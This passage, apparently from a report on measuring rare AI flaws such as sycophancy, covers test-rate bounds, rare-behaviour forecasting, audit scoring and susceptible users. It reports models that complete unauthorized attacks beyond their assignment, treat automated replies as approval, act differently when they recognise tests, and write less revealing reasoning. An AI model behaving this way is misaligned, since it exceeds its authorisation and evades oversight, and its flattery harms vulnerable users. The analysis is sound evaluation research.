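| Completes an attack outside the assignment | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

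The first two rows are for the highest reasoning setting, and the fourth assumes at most one flag per task. Sol's rate varies by a factor of almost 500 across the table. Each row measures a different behavior, so the rates shouldn't be averaged, but all the behaviors are forms of acting beyond what was authorized. A company that wanted to report one frequency for this disposition could therefore justify very different numbers, depending on which behavior it chose.

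The order of the two models also reverses, with Astra doing better in every OpenAI setting and much worse in AISI's. A difference in ability may explain part of this, because AISI's rate counts completed attacks, and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. Missing safeguards do not explain it, because OpenAI ran the barrier and planted-prize tests without its production safeguards, and AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks.

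AISI's setup probably affected the rate too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain refusal might have produced a lower rate. Help Net Security reported that Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the assignment to listed, local systems.

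A small change in setting can affect how often a model misbehaves, even on the same tasks. In the office software, OpenAI also tested the models with written instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With these instructions, Sol's rate of unauthorized outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. Customers get the instructions by default, so the lower rates are the relevant ones for them.

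### What a clean test result can prove

A tester who runs 3,000 conversations and sees no sycophancy has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time solves this equation:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%
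```

When a behavior never appears in testing, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If 3,000 tests of a chatbot find no sycophancy, the bound is about 0.1%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that result doesn't rule out 100,000 sycophantic conversations a day, though the true number may be far smaller, even zero. Lowering the bound to 100 conversations a day would take three million tests with no sycophancy.

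The bound also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the grader catches every case. If the grader misses half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the testers left out the kind of conversation in which the model flatters people, the bound does not apply to ordinary use. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

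When a test does find cases, the calculation gives a range. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are compatible with a true rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%, and Sol's 73 flags are compatible with a rate between about 0.11% and 0.17%. The difference between them is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the labels could still be wrong.

A low rate per conversation can become a high one for a person who talks to the model a lot. At 0.1% per conversation, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 conversations is

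```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632, or 63%
```

Someone who has three conversations a day reaches 1,000 in less than a year.

If a model flatters the user in 0.1% of conversations, and flattery in one conversation doesn't make it more likely in the next, someone who has 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of being flattered at least once. But the rate per conversation would also be 0.1% if the model flattered one user in 1,000 in every conversation and never flattered the others. A user's chance of ever being flattered would then be only 0.1%, but each affected user would be flattered 1,000 times. Real chatbots probably fall somewhere in between, because memory and personal habits make one person's conversations resemble each other. A company can show which pattern its model follows by publishing the rate per user alongside the rate per conversation. These rates don't show whether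 the affected users are also the ones most easily harmed.

### Forecasting what the tests missed

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, but some of its prompts may have come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to estimate how a model would behave at a much larger scale. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

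A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, either from many repeated answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
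2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10⁵. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. On a straight line, it falls by another sixth of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about one in 15,000 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and one in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

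Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of *n* prompts once. This is the same calculation that gave 63%, except that each prompt has its own probability. They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to get instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used a new method to make forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores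 and not just the highest, had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

A second experiment is more relevant to behavioral flaws because it involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation.

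The method adds little for everyday sycophancy, because the number of flattering replies depends on the average rate, which a few thousand conversations can measure well enough. It would be more useful for a rare and dangerous form, such as praise for starvation, that might never appear in a test of that size. Even then, the forecast needs test prompts that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, and going from 1,000 tests to 100 million conversations a day would require five.

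### What an audit score measures

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool for testing models in simulated conversations. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing documents and tools. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities. These include deceiving the user and encouraging delusions, which Anthropic considers an extreme form of sycophancy.

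Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 situations. Five models took turns as auditor, producing 555 transcripts for each model under test. The same five then scored every transcript, producing 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. Anthropic published the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

An average severity score doesn't show how often a behavior occurs. If a judge scores ten transcripts and gives nine of them a 1 and the other a 10, the average is 1.9. A model that gets nine 2s and a single 1 has the same average, although it never did anything serious. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores mix prevalence with severity, and that the average for any one behavior includes many situations that aren't designed to bring it out. The averages are therefore rarely useful in absolute terms and are mainly used to compare models.

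Researchers can turn the scores into a rate by setting a threshold. When Anthropic studied whistleblowing, in which a model reports its own organization to outsiders, it counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10. This gives an actual share of transcripts, but they come from tests designed to provoke the behavior, and the share depends on the judge. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, tended to give either a 1 or a 10, which would distort any count based on a threshold.

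### When the model recognizes the test

All of these estimates rely on a model behaving in tests as it does with real users. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Anthropic found that Petri's transcripts contained many clues that the conversations were tests. Some messages carried dates from before the model's training ended, and the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats.

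A larger sample does not correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 2,700 of 3,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it usually behaves. Only the other 300 tests are informative, so if the behavior never appears, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%, not 0.1%. At 100 million conversations a day, the test then cannot rule out a million daily cases, rather than 100,000. In practice, the tester does not know how many tests the model recognized.

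The error can go in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects a grade, or it may attack a target more readily because it has concluded the target isn't real. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results on Astra. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it still thought the model might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation.

Judges that rely on a model's written reasoning can also miss misbehavior that the reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI identified misbehavior in its simulated coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning, but it also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior.

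More realistic tests should help measure how often a behavior occurs. For the third version of the testing tool Petri, Anthropic released an add-on that runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. The most direct check is to sample real conversations after release, but by then users have already been exposed to the behavior.

### Frequency bands for drug side effects

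European drug leaflets use five standard bands to describe how common a side effect is, based on the share of patients who experience it. The last column applies the same shares to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| Band | Share of patients | Equivalent in conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | At least 10 million |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 million to 10 million |
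| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 10,000 |

Another label covers side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data. It would fit the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

Fixed bands would improve on the undefined words in a form such as FLARE-AI, where one reporter may call a behavior "uncommon" and another may call it "rare". They also suit approximate measurements. On the simulated coding tasks, Sol's serious flags would fall in the "uncommon" band and Astra's in the "rare" band, and sampling error would not move either model into another band.

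Chatbots would need a different denominator, though. A leaflet counts patients, who usually take a drug in a known dose for a limited time, but some chatbot users ask one question a year and others talk to the chatbot all day. A behavior that appears in 0.1% of conversations is uncommon when counted by conversation, but very common among people who have had 1,000 independent conversations, since 63% of them have encountered it. A frequency band for a chatbot would need to specify the unit and, for users, the period.

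The lowest band is also too wide. A behavior that occurs in one conversation out of 20,000 and one that occurs in one out of 100 million would both count as very rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would happen 5,000 times a day and the second once. This may not matter for an annoying habit, but for a behavior like encouraging someone to starve, a developer would want several more bands below 1 in 10,000. Telling those bands apart would require either millions of tests or a sample of real conversations.

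A drug's leaflet can stay accurate for years because the drug doesn't change, but an AI model can change quickly. OpenAI replaced the April version of GPT-4o within days, and rewriting a system prompt can change a model's behavior overnight. Each frequency band would therefore need to come with the model version, the setting and the dates of the measurement, and the developer would have to measure again after every update.

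## Who is affected and in what setting

The same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I feel fine now, so I'm going to stop taking my epilepsy tablets," and it answers, "That sounds sensible. You know your own body best." Stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly can bring on seizures, and some seizures are fatal. The danger depends on who reads the reply and where:

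- A novelist is trying out dialogue for a character. Nobody is taking any tablets, so the worst result is a weak chapter.
- A patient with epilepsy is using a general chatbot at home and means every word.
- Another patient is using an app from her epilepsy clinic. She may be readier to follow the reply because it seems to come from her doctors, but a nurse may also read the conversation and call her in time.

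A score set before release has to cover all three. A worst-case score overstates the severity of the novelist's exchange, and a score for the average user understates the danger to the patients, because their conversations are averaged with millions of ordinary ones.

A susceptible user is more likely than other users to be harmed by the same output, or is harmed more severely by it. Many researchers write "vulnerable user", but "susceptible" avoids confusion with security vulnerabilities. Susceptibility depends on the type of harm, so a patient who would follow bad advice about medication may be hard to fool about money. It also changes over time, for example after someone loses a job or a partner.

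### Rating advice for a known user

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety rating changes when the rater knows who asked. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, based on what people ask on Reddit, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions contained no personal details.

People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high susceptibility. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health, family and friends. The highly susceptible clients had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to help them.

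Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers once for a generic user and again for each client. It assessed how likely and how severe any harm would be and how good the answer's safeguards were, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

| Rated for | Financial advice | Health advice |
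|---|---|---|
| A generic user | 4.6 to 5.0 | 5.0 to 5.1 |
| A client with low susceptibility | 5.4 to 5.8 | 5.1 to 5.4 |
| A client with medium susceptibility | 4.4 to 4.9 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| A client with high susceptibility | 2.9 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.0 |

For highly susceptible clients, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). One of these clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended eating less and weighing oneself once or twice a week. It advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end. The answer is reasonable for most adults but could trigger a relapse in this client.

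A second case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the first step in the answer is to put it in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues object that he would earn about 4% on his savings while paying more than 20% on his debt. But the next step in the answer is to pay off expensive debt, and waiting a month to do that would cost him about $47.

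The scoring rules also produced part of the drop. They allowed the rater, o3, to take off a point for highly susceptible users and add one for users with strong resources, on top of any effect the profile had on its other judgments. If o3 always took off the point, the rules account for about half of the drop of 1.8 to 2.2 points. They could account for the whole rise among clients with low susceptibility, which was always less than a point. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and they advise caution about the exact sizes of these changes. The direction was the same for all three models.

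Rating for a generic user can also make a reply look more dangerous than it is. The scoring rules give "Stop taking prescribed medication immediately" as an example of virtually certain harm. A rater who applied this to the epilepsy reply, and counted death as the possible harm, would have to give it a 1 or 2. That score is sensible for the patients, but a rater who saw only the words would give the novelist's exchange the same score.

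### Adding context to the question

Real users often say something about themselves, and a model that knows more about them may answer more safely. In their second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. They used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention.

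The added facts helped highly susceptible clients most, but their scores only rose from about 3 to almost 4. With the five facts that professionals chose, the gap between the generic and the personal rating shrank from nearly 2 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 for financial advice, and from about 2 points to 1.3 or 1.4 for health advice. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that context in the question does not close the gap. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for health advice than for financial advice, because the one-point allowance in the scoring rules could explain all of the remaining financial gap.

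Who chose the facts made no significant difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, the lists shared an average of 4.5 of the top five facts. But people may mention less in a real conversation than they say they would in a survey. The professionals also disagreed with one another on some topics. Their agreement on which facts matter was 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.15 for alcohol, drugs and other risky habits, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Different experts filling in a scoring form with a field for "relevant facts about the user" would therefore give different answers in the area where the stakes may be highest.

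### Susceptible users in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They wanted to find out how many susceptible people use a chatbot and what it tells them, which tests with invented clients cannot show. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own or acts against their own values. They mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, because what a person values is seldom clear from a transcript.

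One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on several four-level scales. Two of the scales are especially useful for scoring sycophancy because one describes the model's behavior and the other describes the user's condition.

| Level | Potential to distort the user's beliefs | The user's condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Stable, with good judgment and enough support |
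| Mild | It is sycophantic or lets a minor error pass | Under some stress but coping |
| Moderate | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | In acute distress, or less able to make decisions |
| Severe | It confirms delusions or makes up information | In crisis or possibly in immediate danger |

The reply to the patient at home would probably count as Moderate on the first scale, because it validates a questionable belief about the tablets. The same reply to the novelist would count as None if the rater could see that the request was for fiction. Sharma and colleagues' raters read whole conversations, so they could often tell whether a request was for fiction.

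Severe potential to distort users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, mainly because the AI sycophantically agreed with what users already believed. Severe potential to take over users' value judgments and severe potential to take over their actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was in a severely susceptible state.

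Sharma and colleagues calculate that, with 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would involve severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 would involve a severely susceptible user. If the two were unrelated, about 250 conversations a day would involve both. But they found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential becomes more common as susceptibility rises, so the true number is probably higher. Multiplying the average rate of a behavior by the average share of susceptible users would therefore underestimate the risk.

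Three other "amplifying factors" had similar associations: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it and depending on it. Conversations in which any of these factors was stronger were also more likely to contain signs of actual rather than potential harm, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. The study can't establish that the factors cause the harm. People in distress may simply bring up subjects on which any chatbot does worse.

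Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development. A company using Claude to build a dating coach should therefore expect a much higher rate than one using it to build a coding tool.

User ratings gave little warning. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that were not their own. A company that waited for complaints would miss users who didn't know that something had gone wrong, such as the patient who happily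 stopped taking her tablets.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential and signs of susceptibility both became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new models, users becoming more open about their problems, or a change in who left ratings. If the users did change, a 2024 severity score would have been out of date a year later, even for an unchanged model.

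The rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "Mild" would pass it on every conversation except those the human rated severe. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one day to the next. Someone who never mentioned being in trouble would have counted as stable.

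### What CVSS can adjust

The CVSS adjustment for setting, which gave a clinic a higher score than a joke-writing app for the same flattery, uses environmental metrics. FIRST says these cover characteristics unique to a user's environment, where the "user" is normally an organization that runs the software. The organization rates its needs and can also change any base metric to suit its installation. According to Rapid7 (2023), a security company, a need is High if a loss would be catastrophic, Medium if serious and Low if limited. In version 3.1, High multiplies the loss by 1.5 and Low halves it.

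Suppose an analyst accepts that the epilepsy reply is a Low loss of integrity, which gives it the same base score of 4.3 as the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company that sells writing software to novelists would get 3.6, like the joke-writing app, if it rated its need for integrity as Low. The epilepsy clinic could rate its need as High and also raise the loss itself from Low to High:

```
Integrity loss = 0.56 × 1.5 = 0.84
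Score          = 6.42 × 0.84 + 2.835 = 8.23, rounded up to 8.3
```

The same reply now scores 3.6 in one product and 8.3 in the other, so the environmental metrics are working as intended. They can distinguish a writing tool from a clinic because the two are separate installations with separate owners.

A general chatbot serves both the novelist and the patient at home through one installation, and CVSS allows only one set of values for it. Using the novelist's values makes the score too low for the patient, while using the patient's makes it too high for nearly everyone else. Averaging across users doesn't help, because if one user in 1,000 were a patient and the rest were like the novelist, the average would be about 3.6, the same as if there were no patients.

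The provider could treat the two groups of users as separate installations and score each one. But CVSS has no field for the size of each group, so a reader couldn't tell whether the 8.3 applied to ten people or ten million. The public would probably see neither score, since the National Vulnerability Database doesn't supply environmental metrics.

### Injury scenarios for consumer goods

Product-safety regulators have long rated products that many different people use at home. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities should rate goods such as toys and electrical appliances. The method starts with a hazard, which the Commission's earlier guidelines, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), define as an intrinsic property of a product that may injure its user. A small part that a child could choke on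 is one example. A disposition such as sycophancy fits this definition better than that of a vulnerability, because a hazard can cause harm without an attacker.

Under the 2024 regulation, an authority goes through these steps:

1. It describes how the hazard leads to an injury, in three to five steps and by the shortest path, starting with an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way.
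2. It grades the injury from 1 to 4. Grade 1 needs first aid at most, and grade 2 may need a visit to the hospital. Grade 3 normally means a hospital stay and more than six months of impaired functioning, or a permanent loss. Grade 4 covers possible death and disability of more than about 10%.
3. It estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities together.
4. It looks up the risk level in a grid.
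5. It repeats the process for any other scenarios and uses the highest level it finds.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
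| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Under the earlier EU guidelines, assessors were to consider scenarios with other consumers, including vulnerable ones, if the first scenario gave less than the highest risk level and they suspected the product was more dangerous. The 2024 regulation mentions only the "type of user", but it still reflects concern for susceptible people. It lists six kinds of product defect that authorities may presume to be a serious risk without calculation, and five involve children.

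### The epilepsy reply as a product hazard

The probabilities in the next table are invented. Each covers one user over one year, instead of a product's lifetime, and assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The injury is death or lasting disability, which is grade 4.

| Step | Novelist | Patient with a general chatbot | Patient with the clinic's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a message about stopping epilepsy tablets | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
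| The chatbot agrees | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| The user stops taking real tablets because of the reply | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Death or lasting disability follows | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| **All four steps** | **1 in 500 million** | **1 in 250,000** | **1 in 25,000** |
| **Risk level** | **Low** | **Medium** | **High** |

The model is equally agreeable in all three columns, and the risk levels differ only because of the users and the setting. The clinic's patients ask about their tablets more often and are more likely to trust the answer. If a nurse checked the app's replies before patients saw them and caught nine out of ten bad ones, the probability would fall to 1 in 250,000 and the risk to Medium. So the clinical setting can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the clinic uses the app.

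Unlike a CVSS score, the result also depends on how often the model misbehaves. If an update made the chatbot agree one time in ten, the risk would rise to High for the patient at home and to Serious for the clinic's patients. These levels are based on rough guesses, so the older EU guidelines suggest moving uncertain inputs up or down a level to see whether the risk changes, and leaning toward the higher risk if it changes easily.

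An assessor can still get a lower risk rating by choosing which steps to include in the scenario. Suppose 1% of a general chatbot's users have epilepsy. If the assessor adds "the user has epilepsy" as the first step, the probability falls from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 25 million, and the risk from Medium to Low. The regulation allows the five steps in this version, although it warns that every added step may reduce the probability considerably. With 500 million users, either calculation gives the same number of injuries, about 20 deaths or lasting disabilities a year.

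To avoid this, assessors should treat susceptibility as a condition that defines the group, not as one more unlikely event in the chain. They should also state the size of the group, because the grid doesn't include it. A chatbot with 500 users would get the same Medium rating as one with 500 million. EU authorities report the number of affected products separately when they have it.

The EU grades suit physical injuries better than most of the harms in Sharma and colleagues' study. A depression that keeps someone from working for a year could qualify as grade 3. But a man who ends his marriage because a chatbot confirmed a false suspicion may never need a doctor, so his loss would barely count under these grades. An assessor would need another column for this kind of harm.

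### When the developer does not know its users

A developer could object that it can't do any of this. It often doesn't know who is using its model, and it may sell the model to other companies whose customers it never meets. Asking every user about illness and debt would be intrusive, and many would refuse or lie.

The developer doesn't need to identify individuals. A toy maker has never met the child who might choke on a loose part, but it knows that small children put things in their mouths. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool to estimate how many of Claude's users were in distress. A developer can also share the work with its customers by publishing how often the model agrees with dangerous plans from different kinds of users. A customer such as a clinic can then add what it knows about its own patients and whether a nurse reads the replies.

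Kempermann and colleagues recommend rating answers separately for groups with different levels of susceptibility. But even three values for each of their 14 factors would produce almost 4.8 million groups. They acknowledge that covering everyone may be impossible and suggest starting with highly susceptible people who ask about high-stakes matters. For the epilepsy reply, two groups would be enough: people who take the medicine and people who don't.

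A developer that wants a single rating could instead score the worst plausible group, much as the EU method uses the highest risk level it finds. This protects the patient, whose risk an average would hide. It could also repeat the problem Spring and colleagues had when they scored a weakness in image classifiers as if every classifier were driving a car. The developer therefore needs a test of plausibility, such as evidence that people in the group use the product in the way being scored. Patients seeking medical advice would pass that test for a general chatbot, but probably not for software that only formats screenplays.

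Scoring a flaw by its effect on the worst-affected group doesn't have to give every flaw the top score, because some flaws, such as praising a weak joke, do little damage even to someone in crisis. Agreeing with a user about epilepsy tablets could be fatal, but a rating based on that risk would still overstate the danger to most users. A developer might respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss medication with anyone, including the novelist. It would be better for the chatbot to ask whether the tablets are real.

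## Harm that builds up over time and across users

Agreeing with someone who wants to stop taking epilepsy tablets can kill them, but most flattering replies do little harm on their own. The harm can build up in one person, who may talk to a sycophantic chatbot every day and gradually come to expect agreement from everyone else. It can also build up across users, if the chatbot leaves millions of people slightly worse off.

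A severity score for a single event misses harm that builds up over time or across users. An analyst who rates one reply can't tell whether it is the user's first or five-hundredth, or how many other people received one like it. Multiplying the score by the number of replies doesn't help much. For one person, the five-hundredth reply may do more harm than the first, or none at all. Across many people, multiplying does give a total, but someone still has to decide how many slight harms are as bad as one death.

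### Repeated exposure of one person

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic:

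- Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.
- They chose their own topics, or received a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology).

Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

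Only the comparisons between conditions were randomized. In the first version of the paper (March 2025), Fang and colleagues reported several small differences, including slightly less loneliness among people who used voice. In the abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they report no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

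The best-known finding is a correlation between heavier use and worse outcomes. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how each person had started. Other events during the month could explain this. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, and adjusting for the first day's answers can't correct for that. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialized less. The study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

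The experiment provides little evidence for or against harm from a behavioral flaw, because none of its nine conditions varied how sycophantic ChatGPT was, and participants used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

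In the first session, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations still grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to like the model less but mind parting from it more, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health.

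Another 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered questions a month later. A warm version of the model didn't detectably change their desire for AI companionship, but it raised the daily users' desire by almost 6 points. A test with only one conversation could have missed this effect. However, Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to daily or single use, and any effect of the single conversation may have faded during the month.

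The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They report results for 1,364 American adults in a three-week experiment. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics that involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could be harmful there.

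Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. But the two groups did not differ in time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, intellectual humility or emotional well-being. Of the four main outcomes that Ibrahim and colleagues had specified in advance, only the preference for advice from the chatbot showed an effect. The researchers had planned the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory, so that result needs repeating.

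The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and then persisted, so it may not have been building up at all. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether their effects would grow or level off over months or years. A simple model shows how much this matters for severity. Suppose each conversation adds an effect *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect remains when the next conversation begins. After *n* conversations, the total is

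```
Total = e × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)
```

The table shows two chatbots that both lower social satisfaction by 0.19 points after 12 conversations, the same difference as in the experiment. The values of *r* are invented, and the last column assumes four conversations a week for a year.

| Share that remains | After 1 conversation | After 12 | After 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
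| 99% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.5 |

An analyst who measured one conversation would rate the first chatbot about five times worse than the second. After three weeks the two would look equally bad, and after a year the second would be almost eight times worse. A score for a single event can therefore rank two flaws in the wrong order, because it measures *e* and not *r*.

Few studies have followed people long enough to measure harm that builds up over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively someone used the chatbots at the start had no direct association with their well-being at the end. But intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still using the chatbots intensively had slightly lower well-being.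 They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. The evidence also fits the opposite explanation, that people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots. Participants reported their later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so nobody can tell which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

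Benefits can also build up. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better emotional and general well-being than students who were not given it. In another study in the review, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness, but texting a randomly chosen person reduced it more. So whether a year with a chatbot counts as harm may depend on what the person would otherwise have done with the time.

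### Small effects on many people

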